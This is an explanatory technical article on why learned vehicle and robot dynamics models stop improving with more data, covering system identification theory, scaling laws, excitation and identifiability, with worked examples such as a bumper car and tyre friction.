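# When More Data Fails to Improve Learned Dynamics Models, and What That Says About Scaling

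## What is a learned dynamics model, and how is its progress with data measured?

A dynamics model is a function that predicts a system's next state from its present state and the action taken. For a vehicle, it predicts motion over the next fraction of a second from the current motion and what the steering and motor are doing. Engineers can derive such a function from the laws of physics. They can also fit some or all of it to recordings of the vehicle in motion, which makes it a learned dynamics model. Control theorists call this fitting "system identification". Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, usually call it "model learning".

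More recorded motion usually makes a learned model more accurate, but sometimes the gains stop or the model gets worse. The reasons matter to anyone who expects more data and computing power to be enough to make robots and self-driving cars reliable.

### A car, its state and its actions

A fairground bumper car is a convenient example. Petri, Baratto and Ferrari Trecate (2025) modelled one in several ways in *System Identification for Dynamic Modeling of Large Steering Angle Vehicles*. They are building a ride on which visitors try to cause collisions and the car steers itself to avoid them. The car has one front wheel, which both steers and drives, and two rear wheels that roll freely. It weighs about 320 kg with its driver.

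The state of the car is its position, heading, forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate (how fast the heading turns) at one instant. The action is the pair of commands sent to the steering and the motor at that instant. A transition consists of a state, the action that accompanied it and the state that followed. Petri and colleagues recorded an hour of driving at ten samples a second, or about 36,000 transitions. A dynamics model is a function f that predicts the next state from the current state and action, so that x(t+1) ≈ f(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state and u the action. A policy is a different function, which outputs the action.

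In the lecture slides *Dynamics Learning*, Toussaint and Hönig (2024) require a "state" to contain enough information about the present that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of the future. Real recordings often don't meet this condition. For example, the weight of the bumper car's passenger changes from one ride to the next and affects how the car accelerates, but it is not in the list above.

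### The bicycle model and the tyre curve

The usual physical starting point is the bicycle model, or single-track model, which treats the two wheels of an axle as one wheel on the car's centre line. For the bumper car this merges only the rear pair. Newton's laws then give the motion. When the car coasts and drag is small, two equations cover its sideways and turning motion:

mass × (rate of change of sideways speed + forward speed × yaw rate) = front side force × cos(steering angle) + rear side force

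moment of inertia × rate of change of yaw rate = front distance × front side force × cos(steering angle) − rear distance × rear side force

The two distances are measured from the car's centre of gravity to the front wheel (0.54 m) and to the rear axle (0.33 m). The moment of inertia measures how strongly the car resists turning.

Most of the uncertainty is in the tyres' side forces, which depend mainly on the slip angle, the angle between the direction a tyre points and the direction it travels. At small slip angles the force grows almost in proportion to the angle, then more slowly, until it levels off at a limit set by friction. Petri and colleagues simplified this curve to a straight line with a flat top. With their fitted values, the front tyre produces about 314 N at a slip angle of 5 degrees and 627 N at 10 degrees, but only 630 N at 20 degrees, because the force stops growing at about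 10 degrees.

That limit is roughly the friction coefficient times the load on the tyre. The car's mass and geometry put about 1,190 N on the front wheel at rest, so a limit of 630 N implies a coefficient of about 0.53. On a wet floor the limit would drop, and a sharp turn that works in the dry could become a slide. In real tyres, the force also levels off gradually near the limit, and Djeumou, Goh and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models*, describe a force that falls again once the tyre slides. How well a simple model works therefore depends on which part of the curve the car operates on. According to *PCARNN-DCBF* (2025), a paper on keeping ground vehicles inside a permitted area, the simplest bicycle models perform well mainly when sideways acceleration is low.

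### Physics, a network, or both

Toussaint and Hönig distinguish three ways to obtain f. In parameter estimation, the engineer writes down the physics and fits only its unknown numbers, such as tyre stiffness. Full regression replaces the physics with a general-purpose function, today usually a neural network, and fits all its weights. Residual modelling keeps the physics and adds a network that predicts only the physics model's error. All three methods fit their numbers in nearly the same way, by minimising the sum, over all recorded transitions, of the squared distance between the recorded and predicted next states.

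Petri and colleagues tried all three on the bumper car and tested each model on a separate 110-second recording. The models differed modestly in normalised squared error, which was 5.97 thousandths for the fitted bicycle model, 5.59 for a network that predicted the velocities directly, and 4.77 for compact physics-inspired equations with a learned correction. The best result, 4.59, came from a network that predicted only the front wheel's speed and the slip angles, which were then converted into motion using the car's geometry.

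In *DynSSM*, Arrafi, Ali and colleagues (2026) found a much larger improvement with a full-size Indy racing car. A physics model alone and a neural network alone had almost the same error in sideways speed, 0.124 and 0.123 m/s. A combined model, which also adjusts the tyre parameters as conditions change, cut the error to 0.019 m/s. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. The main difference is that the racing team trained on a road course in Indiana and tested on a speedway in Las Vegas, while the bumper car's training and test data came from the same 7 by 12 metre arena.

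### One-step error, rollouts and control

One-step error is the error in predicting the next state from the true present state. Fitting usually minimises this error, but a controller needs predictions further ahead. In a rollout, the model predicts the next state from a true starting state, then repeatedly predicts from its own last prediction. Rollout error is the error after many such steps. The bumper car's 110-second test was a rollout of about 1,100 steps, although training had used only one-step error. Errors tend to grow during a rollout. In *DLO-Anything* (Streloke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), the mean rollout error of a learned model of simulated cables in a robot's grip rose from 0.71 cm after half a second to 3.99 cm after six seconds.

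Rollouts matter because model predictive control uses them to choose actions. Several times a second, the controller uses the dynamics model to roll out a set of candidate action sequences from the car's current state, such as braking, swerving left, or swerving right at half throttle. It scores the predicted paths, for example by how close they come to other cars. It carries out only the start of the best sequence, then measures the state again and repeats the process. The new measurements keep errors from accumulating indefinitely, but every decision still depends on a rollout. Djeumou and colleagues put a learned tyre model into an existing controller of this family and made a Toyota Supra drift by itself, at speeds of up to 45 mph across their experiments. After a change of tyres, three minutes of manual driving gave them enough data to refit the model.

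One-step error and rollout error need not move together, so a graph of progress is hard to interpret without knowing which error it shows. In *Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026), which studies neural dynamics models for robots, one-step error on flat ground fell from 0.0023 to 0.0022 to 0.0021 as the share of training data used rose from 20 to 40 to 60 per cent. Over the same range, the error of a ten-second rollout, relative to distance, went from 4.2 to 8.1 to 7.0 per cent. Some of the rise in rollout error may be chance, because the experiment did not average over repeated training runs.

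### Volume and variety

Volume is how much data there is, and variety is how many different conditions and motions the data cover. Another hour of bumper car data with the same passenger in the same arena would add volume, and an hour with a heavier passenger or on a wet floor would add variety as well.

Teams measure the amount of data in hours, time steps, laps, trajectories (continuous stretches of motion) or windows (short clips of a trajectory), and the choice of unit affects how large a dataset seems. *Dynamics Modeling using Visual Terrain Features for High-Speed Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (2024) used about two million five-second windows. Laid end to end, they would last about 2,800 hours, but the logs span a single year, so the windows almost certainly overlap and the vehicle drove for far less time than that.

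Variety has no standard unit, so researchers list the terrains, sites, seasons, vehicles or types of manoeuvre in their data. Those two million windows came from four environments, with 64 per cent from one part of the Mojave Desert. The dataset in *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* (2026) holds only 16.3 hours of data, but it covers two sites in all four seasons, with grass, gravel, snow, ice and mud. Simulation makes it easier to increase both the amount and variety of data. *AnyCar to Anywhere* (2024) describes a first training stage of 200 million simulated time steps, in a dataset that deliberately varies the car, terrain, scenario and controller.

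A large driving dataset can contain little information because successive moments of a drive are similar. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), robot trajectories are so correlated that much of a robot dataset behaves like repeated data. Toussaint and Hönig tell their students that most papers undervalue data generation, and that good ideas about it may matter more than the details of the learning method.

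### The learning curve

A learning curve plots error against the amount of training data. To draw one for the bumper car, an experimenter would train the same kind of model on one, two, four and eight hours of driving, then measure each model's error on held-out data, which play no part in training. A single training set can mislead, so it is better to average over several of each size. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of such work, Viering and Loog (2021) report that one formula often fits well:

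E(N) = floor + a N^(−b)

Here N is the amount of data, measured in any consistent unit, and E(N) is the model's error after training on that much data. The floor is the error that remains no matter how much data of the same kind one adds. The number a is the error above the floor when N is 1, and the exponent b sets how quickly the error above the floor shrinks as N grows.

To halve the part above the floor, the data must grow by a factor of 2^(1/b). With b = 0.5 the factor is 2², or 4. With b = 0.1 it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Suppose the bumper car's rollout error has a floor of 5 cm and stands at 25 cm after one hour of data:

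| Hours of data | Error if b = 0.5 | Error if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 cm | 25 cm |
| 4 | 15 cm | 22.4 cm |
| 16 | 10 cm | 20.2 cm |
| 64 | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm |
| 1,024 | 5.6 cm | 15 cm |

Exponents near both values occur in practice. Streloke and colleagues fitted 0.50 for the number of simulated scenes, with an error floor that fell as they added new kinds of motion. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) fitted 0.11, without a floor, for the one-step error of a network in a synthetic environment. At that rate, halving the error takes about 550 times as much data. Because their error is a squared distance, halving the distance itself would take roughly 300,000 times as much. Exponents can therefore be compared only when they describe the same kind of error.

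A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts error from the amount of data, model size or computing power. The idea became prominent through language models, after Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that test error falls as a power law in all three, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, described the error of both image and language models with power laws that level off. These formulas summarize measurements, and Viering and Loog consider the power law no more than a good candidate for their shape. A power law can also fail to describe how error changes when there is little data. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Learning-based Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2025), models of a motor system first did no better than guessing, then improved quickly, then improved smoothly from about 8,000 to 64,000 data points.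 Within that last range, small experiments could predict the results of larger ones.

As data accumulate, the error of a dynamics model can keep falling, level off or rise. It keeps falling while the removable part is still large, though at b = 0.1 the progress may be too slow to notice. It can also level off early. James, Anderson and Da Lio (2020), in *Longitudinal Vehicle Dynamics*, predicted the forward speed of an ordinary road car and found that the accuracy of their data-driven models hardly changed until they cut the training data below about 600 seconds. All the driving stayed well within the tyres' grip, so this result covers only gentle driving. In the cable experiment, with a single kind of motion, doubling the data from 12,000 to 24,000 scenes brought no improvement. The team used the same number of training steps for every dataset, which may partly explain this.

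The formula cannot describe an error that rises. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) examined a large collection of learning curves and found that about 14 per cent departed significantly from the expected shape, either because error rose at some point or because the gains did not diminish steadily. The data were tables for classification tasks, so the figure does not apply to vehicles. The share also varied widely by method, from 1.5 per cent for decision trees to 28 per cent for a standard neural network and 58 per cent for one version of the support vector machine, an older classification method. On some of the rising curves, error peaked and then fell again as more data was added, while on others it never came back down.

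## What does system identification theory promise as data accumulate?

Control theorists can state exact conditions under which a model's parameters keep approaching their true values as data accumulate, and can calculate how fast. The clearest case is a linear system, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and action plus a random disturbance:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

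The disturbance w could be, for example, the effect of a bump in the floor. A and B are matrices of fixed numbers, and identifying the system means estimating them. The bumper car roughly fits this form when it drives at a steady speed and its slip angles stay small. Its state is then its sideways speed and yaw rate, and its action is the steering angle, so A has four unknown numbers and B has two.

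### Least squares and the information matrix

Least squares is the standard name for the fitting method described earlier, which minimises the sum of squared one-step errors. It is easiest to follow when the state is a single number and there is no action, so that x(t+1) = a x(t) + w(t) and only a is unknown. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives the estimate

â = Σ x(t+1) x(t) / Σ x(t)²

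and replacing x(t+1) with a x(t) + w(t) gives the estimate's error:

â − a = Σ w(t) x(t) / Σ x(t)²

The numerator is a sum of positive and negative random terms, which partly cancel. The denominator is a sum of squares, so it never decreases. More data therefore tend to shrink the error, provided the state keeps moving.

The error for a full system has the same shape. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, a survey of the field, stack the state and action at each moment into one column, z(t), and write

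estimate − truth = [Σ w(t) z(t)ᵀ] × [Σ z(t) z(t)ᵀ]⁻¹

The second sum is the information matrix, which the survey calls the Gram matrix. It adds up the products of every pair of entries in z(t) over the whole recording, so for the car it is a three-by-three matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how much one combination of sideways speed, yaw rate and steering varied during the recording. If a combination hardly varied, its eigenvalue is small, the matrix's inverse is large, and the same noise produces a larger error. If a combination never varied, the inverse does not exist, and many different models fit the recording equally well.

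Persistence of excitation requires the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix to grow without limit as the recording gets longer. To obtain a rate, Tsiamis and colleagues use a stronger version, in which this eigenvalue grows at least in proportion to the number of time steps, T. They then split the error into two factors. The first is the noise sum multiplied by the inverse square root of the information matrix, which barely grows with T because a large state enlarges both the noise sum and the matrix. The second is the inverse square root again, which shrinks like 1/√T. The parameter error therefore follows the learning curve with b = 0.5 and no floor, apart from logarithmic factors. Random steering commands are enough to satisfy the condition for the car. Driving that never varies some combination of state and action violates it, however long the recording.

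### A worked example with one unknown

In the one-number system, suppose that a lies between 0 and 1 and that the disturbances have variance 1. Each disturbance fades gradually and the leftovers add up, so the average value of x² is 1/(1 − a²). The denominator of the error is then about T/(1 − a²), and the numerator has a standard deviation of about the square root of that. Dividing one by the other gives the standard deviation of the error:

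√((1 − a²)/T)

The statisticians Mann and Wald proved that this becomes exact as the recording's length goes to infinity. The bumper car's data has ten samples a second, so 1,000 steps take 100 seconds and 100,000 steps take about 2.8 hours.

| a | Steps for a disturbance to fade, 1/(1 − a) | Error in a, T = 1,000 | Error in a, T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.0032 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.027 | 0.0027 |
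| 0.9 | 10 | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0045 | 0.00045 |

A hundred times the data cuts the error to a tenth in every row. The rows also show that a system that settles quickly is harder to learn. Its state stays closer to zero, so each new disturbance is larger in comparison. The size of the disturbances does not appear in the formula because larger disturbances add noise to the estimate but also move the state more, and the two effects cancel.

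As *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) explains, Simchowitz and colleagues showed in 2018 that their error bound for linear systems does not worsen, and even improves, when disturbances take longer to fade. This is surprising because the similar moments of a long drive usually add little information. In a simulation with 25 states, Tsiamis and colleagues found that a single continuous trajectory gave about the same error as independently drawn data, even when disturbances took about 100 steps to fade. The same A and B govern every state of a linear system, so data from one part of the state space help predict motion in the rest. This is not true of a car whose tyres behave differently at different slip angles, so data from an hour of gentle cornering are little help in predicting a slide.

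One-step prediction error can also level off while the estimate of a is still improving. An error in a changes the next prediction in proportion to x, so on average it adds (1 − a²)/T × 1/(1 − a²) = 1/T to the squared one-step error, whatever the value of a. The unpredictable disturbance contributes 1, for a total of 1 + 1/T. At T = 1,000 the one-step error is already within 0.1 per cent of its minimum, and its learning curve would look flat. But the typical error in a still falls tenfold between T = 1,000 and T = 100,000, which makes rollouts more accurate. With a = 0.9, the effect of a push falls to 35 per cent of its original size after ten steps. A model whose estimate of a is one standard deviation too high predicts 41 per cent at T = 1,000, where the estimate is 0.914, and 35.4 per cent at T = 100,000.

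### Burn-in and the finite-sample bounds

Mann and Wald's formula describes endless recordings. More recent work gives guarantees for recordings of a definite length. Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues (2023), in *A Tutorial on the Non-Asymptotic Theory of System Identification*, give their typical form:

error ∝ noise scale × √((dimension + log(1/δ)) / samples)

The dimension measures how many unknowns there are, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

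The guarantee starts only after a burn-in time, the least data needed for the information matrix to become invertible and reliably large in every direction. Each row of A and B together has one unknown per state variable and one per action, and each transition supplies one equation per row. The bumper car's linear model therefore needs at least 3 transitions, and a humanoid robot with 53 state variables and 23 actions would need at least 76, even with no noise. The burn-in is longer when disturbances and commands reach some states only through other states.

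For a stable system with random commands, Tsiamis and colleagues give a fuller version. The estimate is within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

T ≥ c × max(τ, 1/(ε² × SNR)) × d × log(d/δ)

where d is the number of state variables plus actions, τ is a number of steps long enough for the disturbances and commands to reach every state, and c is a constant. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the least varied combination of state and action divided by the largest variance of the disturbance. Doubling d takes slightly more than twice the data if SNR stays the same. The survey also gives lower bounds showing that no other method can do much better than least squares here. The constants in such bounds are usually large, so the formula is better for comparing systems than for deciding how many hours to record.

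The guarantee requires the true system to belong to the model class, which here means that it must be linear. The bumper car breaks this condition once its front tyre reaches the friction limit, and least squares then fits a compromise that depends on the mix of turns in the recording. Each disturbance must also average zero whatever happened before it. A heavier passenger affects every step of a ride in the same way, and leaving such an input out of the model can cause an error that more data never removes. The commands and disturbances must also excite every direction, and the system must not diverge from rest on its own.

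Finally, the basic theory assumes that sensors measure the whole state. *Finite Sample Analysis of Stochastic System Identification* (Tsiamis and Pappas, 2019) relaxes this assumption for linear systems driven only by noise. Its method predicts future sensor readings from a window of past ones, and the error still falls like 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of readings. The window has to lengthen slowly as N grows. The method recovers A only up to a change of coordinates, because different internal descriptions produce identical readings.

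### Linear systems that need exponentially many samples

Doubling the dimension roughly doubles the data needed only if the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same, and in some systems that ratio falls sharply as the dimension grows. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021) show this in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* with a chain of n states. Random disturbances act directly only on the first and last states. Each of the others is driven only by the next state in the chain, and the coupling ρ between neighbours is weaker than 0.5.

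With ρ = 0.25, for example, even a steady motion shrinks to a third of its size at each link. In a chain of ten states, motion that starts at state 10 reaches state 2 about 6,600 times smaller. The effect of state 2 on state 1 is then almost impossible to estimate, because state 2 hardly moves while state 1 has full-sized noise of its own. Tsiamis and Pappas proved that, for a class of systems containing such chains and for some choice of ε and δ, every possible method needs at least

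N ≥ 4^(n−3) / (3ε²) × log(1/δ)

samples in the worst case. Each added state multiplies this minimum by four. Going from 5 states to 15 multiplies it by about a million, which would turn an hour of recording into about 120 years.

Stronger commands can make up for the weak coupling, but their energy has to grow exponentially with the length of the chain, and real motors have limits. Adding actuators along the chain works better. In simulations of a related chain, the amount of data needed appeared to grow exponentially when commands entered only at the last state, but far more slowly when they entered at every second state. Tsiamis and Pappas proved a matching upper bound, in which the exponential growth depends on the number of steps that commands and disturbances need to reach every state. A system with many states can therefore be easy to learn if it has enough actuators, or if noise reaches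 every state directly.

Cars are short chains, since the road and the steering act almost directly on sideways speed and yaw rate. A long, limp cable that a robot holds at one end is closer to a long chain, though the theorem covers only linear systems. The bound also concerns the accuracy of A rather than the accuracy of predictions. If a link is hard to learn because one state hardly moves, it also has little effect on predictions until something pushes that state directly.

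Control can be hard to learn for a similar reason. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, proved that learning to stabilise a system with fewer commands than states can also take exponentially many samples. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) describes systems that are easy to identify but exponentially hard to learn to stabilise. Some of them have nearly equal parameters and produce similar recordings, yet no single controller stabilises them all.

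### Power laws in neural models

Guarantees for linear systems do not cover neural networks directly, but networks that learn dynamics often follow power laws too. The motor model described earlier comes from *Neural Scaling Laws for Learning-based Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, by Hannes Gernandt and two colleagues. They simulated the motor, two masses joined by springs, and an iron ball held up by a magnet, all without noise. They also used recordings from two real electronic circuits, the Wiener-Hammerstein circuit and the Silverbox, which are standard tests. The simulated datasets ran from about a hundred points to more than 50,000, and the circuit datasets reached 80,000 and 64,000. For each dataset size, the team took the lowest error among many networks of different sizes and training lengths, so their curves show the best result found rather than a typical one.

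The fitted formula joins several power laws at "breaks", where the exponent changes. At the largest datasets, the exponents for absolute error were 0.74 for the motor, 0.63 for the Wiener-Hammerstein circuit, 0.47 for the Silverbox and 0.29 for the springs. None of these four fits has a floor. The exponent of 0.5 from linear theory falls within this range, but the theory doesn't predict the exponents for the simulated systems, which have no noise to average out. Their error must come from the network's imperfect approximation of the true function.

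Error trends on small datasets predicted later trends poorly. The Silverbox error stayed flat until about 700 points, then fell with an exponent of about 1.2 until about 4,400 points, and after that with an exponent of 0.47. The flat start resembles a burn-in, though a network may need a minimum amount of data for other reasons. For the springs, the trend changed at roughly 10,000 points. Just before that, doubling the data cut the error by a factor of more than eight. Afterwards, doubling the data cut it by only 18 per cent, so a forecast from the smaller datasets would have been far too optimistic.

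Linear theory applies more directly to the models in *Scaling Law of Neural Koopman Operators* (Abuduweili, Pang and colleagues, 2026). In these models, a network turns the state into a longer list of features, and a linear equation predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. If the features are frozen, the equation can be estimated by ordinary least squares. The team tested this case on a simulated pendulum with up to 8,000 independent transitions. For every number of features from 4 to 66, the part of the error due to limited data fell as a power of the number of transitions, with an exponent between 0.50 and 0.52, as theory predicts.

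The rest of the error arose because the features could not describe the pendulum exactly. More data did not reduce this error floor. Adding features lowered it but increased the amount of data needed. With 10 transitions or fewer, 4 features predicted best, and from 5,120 transitions on, 66 features did. The amount of data needed grows slightly faster than the number of features. Suppose each of 100 features marks one region of the state space. Least squares learns nothing about a region without a sample, and reaching all 100 by chance takes about 520 samples on average if every region is equally likely, and many more if some are rarely visited.

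The main experiments trained the features and the linear equation together on six systems. The training sets held 1,000 to 140,000 samples of 15 consecutive transitions each, or up to 2.1 million transitions. The team fitted a power law plus a floor to the squared error of 15-step rollouts. Halving the fitted exponents makes them comparable with the 0.5 of linear theory, which describes error before squaring.

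| System | Exponent for squared error | Exponent halved | Growth in data that halves the unsquared error above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinova robot arm (real) | 2.03 | 1.02 | 2 times |
| Double pendulum | 1.21 | 0.61 | 3 times |
| Damped pendulum | 1.16 | 0.58 | 3 times |
| Go2 four-legged robot | 0.65 | 0.33 | 8 times |
| G1 humanoid robot | 0.52 | 0.26 | 14 times |
| Franka robot arm | 0.44 | 0.22 | 23 times |

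Models of the simulated Franka arm and the two simulated walking robots improved much more slowly than least squares with fixed features. Abuduweili and colleagues suggest that extra data mainly helped the network find better features, and that feet striking the ground may make those features harder to find for the walking robots. The fits predicted error well within the tested range. When the team left out the largest dataset and predicted its error from the smaller ones, the predictions were off by a median of 1.1 per cent.

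The Kinova arm, the only real machine among the six, had the steepest curve. Its squared error fell by a factor of 10 to 40 as the training set grew to 16,000 samples, then stayed at about 0.0001 up to 140,000. The team think sensor noise is a plausible cause of this floor. They suggest the error fell so fast at first because a planner generated the arm's motions and produced only smooth, efficient paths. The test recording came from a later day but contained the same kind of motion, so the low error does not show how well the model would predict a jerky movement or a collision.

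## What can a recording fail to reveal, however long it is?

Persistence of excitation requires varied motion, and ordinary driving doesn't provide enough of it. Drivers avoid some motions altogether, such as skids. They also steer in response to what the car is doing, so a fitted model can mix up the effect of the steering with the car's own behaviour. More hours of the same driving fix these problems very slowly or not at all.

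### The grip limit in gentle driving

On the bumper car's simplified tyre curve, turns with slip angles below about 10 degrees contain no information about the friction limit. The force of a real tyre bends away from the straight line earlier, so gentle turns do contain a trace of it. The brush model, a standard formula that treats the tread as a row of elastic bristles, shows how faint that trace is:

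F = μ Fz (3z − 3z² + z³), with z = C tan(α) / (3 μ Fz)

F is the side force, α the slip angle and Fz the load on the tyre. The friction coefficient μ limits the force, and the cornering stiffness C sets the slope of the curve at small slip angles. The quantity z is 0 when the tyre rolls straight ahead and 1 when its whole contact patch slides. Beyond that point the force stays at μ Fz.

Suppose an engineer already knows C and wants to find μ from measured forces. The derivative of F with respect to μ tells her how much the force would change if the friction changed. Since μ appears both in front of the bracket and inside z, and dz/dμ = −z/μ, the derivative has two parts:

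dF/dμ = Fz (3z − 3z² + z³) − Fz z (3 − 6z + 3z²) = Fz (3z² − 2z³)

The terms proportional to z cancel. In a gentle turn, the force is close to C tan(α) whatever the friction, because friction affects only the much smaller z² term.

Now suppose that each force reading has independent random noise of 5 per cent of the load. With N readings at the same z, the standard error of the friction estimate is 0.05 / ((3z² − 2z³) √N). Bringing it down to 0.02 takes 6.25 / (3z² − 2z³)² readings. For a tyre with μ = 0.9:

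| z | Sideways acceleration | (dF/dμ) / Fz | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 g | 0.007 | 119,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 g | 0.028 | 8,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 g | 0.104 | 580 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 g | 0.5 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.90 g | 1 | 6 |

At ten readings a second, 8,000 readings take 13 minutes and 119,000 take a little over three hours. Those times assume that the errors average out, and some errors don't. A road that slopes sideways by about half a degree adds a constant force of 1 per cent of the load. At z = 0.1, this shifts the friction estimate by about 0.01/0.028, or 0.36, however many readings there are. That figure treats the curve as a straight line near the true value of 0.9. Solving the equation exactly gives an estimate of 1.48 if the extra force points one way and 0.64 if it points the other.

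In practice the engineer must estimate C as well. At z = 0.1, an error of 1 per cent in C shifts the friction estimate by about 0.08. If every reading comes from the same slip angle, she cannot separate C from friction, because she has one force and two unknowns. If the readings are spread evenly from z = 0 to z = 0.1, she needs about 39,000 when she knows C and about 490,000 when she doesn't. If they are spread evenly from zero up to the limit, 23 readings are enough to estimate both C and friction.

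A model with the wrong friction coefficient can therefore predict gentle driving very well. On a wet road with μ = 0.5, the force in the gentle turn at z = 0.1 differs from the dry-road force by only 2 per cent of the load, less than half the noise on a single reading. But in an emergency stop from 72 km/h, the shortest possible braking distance is 23 metres on the dry road and 41 metres on the wet one.

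### Three minutes of drifting

If readings near the limit are so informative, a short recording of hard driving should be enough to fit a tyre model. The drifting experiment of Djeumou and colleagues supports this. After the change of tyres, a safety driver drove manually for three minutes on a skidpad, mixing ordinary cornering with drifts. Fitting the new tyre model took less than 15 seconds on a laptop. The car then drifted around a figure of eight by itself with a typical sideways error of 0.27 m, compared with 0.40 m on the old tyres after about an hour of recorded driving.

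The team's benchmark, a version of the brush model, had an error of 2.02 m on the new tyres, and the safety driver ended that run early because the error made him uncomfortable. The benchmark was at a disadvantage because the team had tuned it to the old tyres and did not refit it for the new ones. But the learned model also had a much smaller error on the old tyres, 0.40 m against the benchmark's 1.77 m.

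It also helped that Djeumou and colleagues built the expected shape of a tyre curve into their model, so they needed data only to fit the details. They suggested updating the curve continuously while driving, and the 2026 racing model of Arrafi and colleagues moves towards this by adjusting its tyre parameters as conditions change. Both approaches still need someone to drive at the limit of grip, which can be done on a skidpad or racetrack but not on a public road.

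### Filling in the missing speeds with physics

Fast driving off road is dangerous, so Maheshwari, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PIAug*, tried to replace the missing recordings with calculations. They trained a network on motion data, camera images and terrain maps from a Yamaha all-terrain vehicle. The real data came only from slow drives, at up to 3 m/s. During training, they took recorded moments and multiplied the starting speed and turning rate by a random factor between 2.5 and 4, but kept the recorded commands. A simple bicycle model then calculated where the vehicle would go. The network learned from both the real and the calculated examples.

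On test drives averaging 5 to 7 m/s, the network's position error was up to 67 per cent lower than that of the bicycle model alone. A network trained only on the slow recordings got worse so quickly at higher speeds that the team left it out of later comparisons. Making the network agree with the bicycle model only at the recorded low speeds helped much less. The team then drove a figure of eight at up to 5 m/s. Both models completed all three runs when the vehicle had to pass within 4 m of each waypoint. When it had to pass within 1 m, the network completed all three runs and the bicycle model completed none.

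The calculated examples contain no measurements of fast driving, and the network can't learn a friction limit from them because the bicycle model assumes that the tyres barely slip. The gain over the bicycle model presumably comes from what the network learned on the slow drives, such as how this vehicle responds to throttle, steering and slopes. This knowledge carries over to higher speeds as long as the tyres hold. The experiment could not show what happens when they lose grip, because sharp turns at high speed on flat ground were too dangerous for the driver and were left out of both the training and the test data.

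### A better fit to worse laws

Missing motion can also make a model look better than it is. Liang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Bias Inheritance in Neural-Symbolic Discovery of Constitutive Closures Under Function-Class Mismatch*, showed this with simulated reaction-diffusion equations, which describe how a substance spreads and reacts. Their networks had to recover two unknown laws, for how fast the substance spreads and how fast it reacts at each concentration. The team trained some on starting patterns with a wide range of concentrations and others on patterns with a narrow range.

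In all three test systems, the narrow data gave a training loss lower by a factor of 23 to 50, and substantially lower error in short rollouts from new starting patterns. But the recovered laws were substantially worse. Liang and colleagues caution that the losses are absolute and tend to be smaller for patterns that barely vary, so the factors overstate the difference in fit.

The reaction law u(1 − u), where u is the concentration, shows how a learned law can go wrong. If u stays between 0.45 and 0.55, the law's value stays between 0.2475 and 0.25, and a constant fits almost as well. But at u = 0.1 the true value is 0.09, and the constant is nearly three times too large. Two laws learned together can also compensate for each other's errors within the narrow range. Similarly, if a vehicle model is fitted to gentle driving, its low error shows only that it works for gentle driving.

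### Unknowns that no motion can separate

Some gaps in what a recording reveals are harmless. Ten numbers describe how mass is distributed in one link of a robot arm: the mass, three for the centre of mass and six for the inertia. Joint torques and motions do not determine all ten, however the arm moves. The simplest case is a link that turns about a fixed vertical axis. The torque needed to accelerate it depends only on its moment of inertia about that axis, so the other nine numbers have no effect.

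When an arm has several links, some parameters appear only in fixed combinations. For two links that swing across a horizontal table, let m be a link's mass, c the distance from its joint to its centre of mass, I its moment of inertia about that centre, and L₁ the length of the first link. These make six unknown masses, distances and inertias, since L₁ is easy to measure. The torques depend on only three combinations of them:

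I₁ + m₁c₁² + m₂L₁², I₂ + m₂c₂² and m₂L₁c₂

Many different arms share the same three combinations of parameters and move identically under the same torques. This ambiguity doesn't harm predictions, because the arm's future motion depends only on those combinations. If an engineer mounted the arm on a cart that speeds up and slows down, predictions would suffer because the torques would also depend on a fourth combination, m₁c₁ + m₂L₁, which can't be determined from the old recordings. By contrast, a car's friction limit starts to matter as soon as the driver brakes hard, with no change to the car or road.

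### What one experiment determines

*Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) shows exactly which parts of a linear model an experiment can and cannot determine. The systems it studies have no random disturbances, so only the starting state and the commands can set anything in motion. The starting state and the columns of B give the first directions in which the system can move, and multiplying these repeatedly by A gives the rest. Together, these directions span what the paper calls the visible subspace, and the recorded motion never leaves it.

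Ulusarslan and colleagues proved that an experiment with sufficiently varied commands completely determines B and how A acts within the visible subspace. If the system has n states and the visible subspace has k dimensions, the rest of A consists of n(n − k) numbers that can take any value without changing the recording. With ten states and six visible dimensions, 40 of the 100 numbers in A are free.

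Suppose a car's steering does not affect its suspension. If the car starts with its suspension at rest and drives on a perfectly smooth floor, the suspension stays at rest, and no recording shows how it bounces. If someone pushes down on the bonnet just before the start, the bounce becomes visible. The starting state also made a large difference in simulations of random systems in which many of the connections between states were missing. As the chance that each entry of the starting state was non-zero rose from 25 to 100 per cent, the share of cases in which one experiment could determine the whole system rose from 27 to 100 per cent.

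The team then ran four fitting methods on simulated recordings from systems with ten states. Without noise, three of them recovered the visible part almost exactly but still got the full system wrong. The fourth, which trained a linear model by gradient descent, did not recover even the visible part exactly, probably because of optimisation difficulties. A fitting method returns one of the many systems that match the recording, often with no sign that the others exist.

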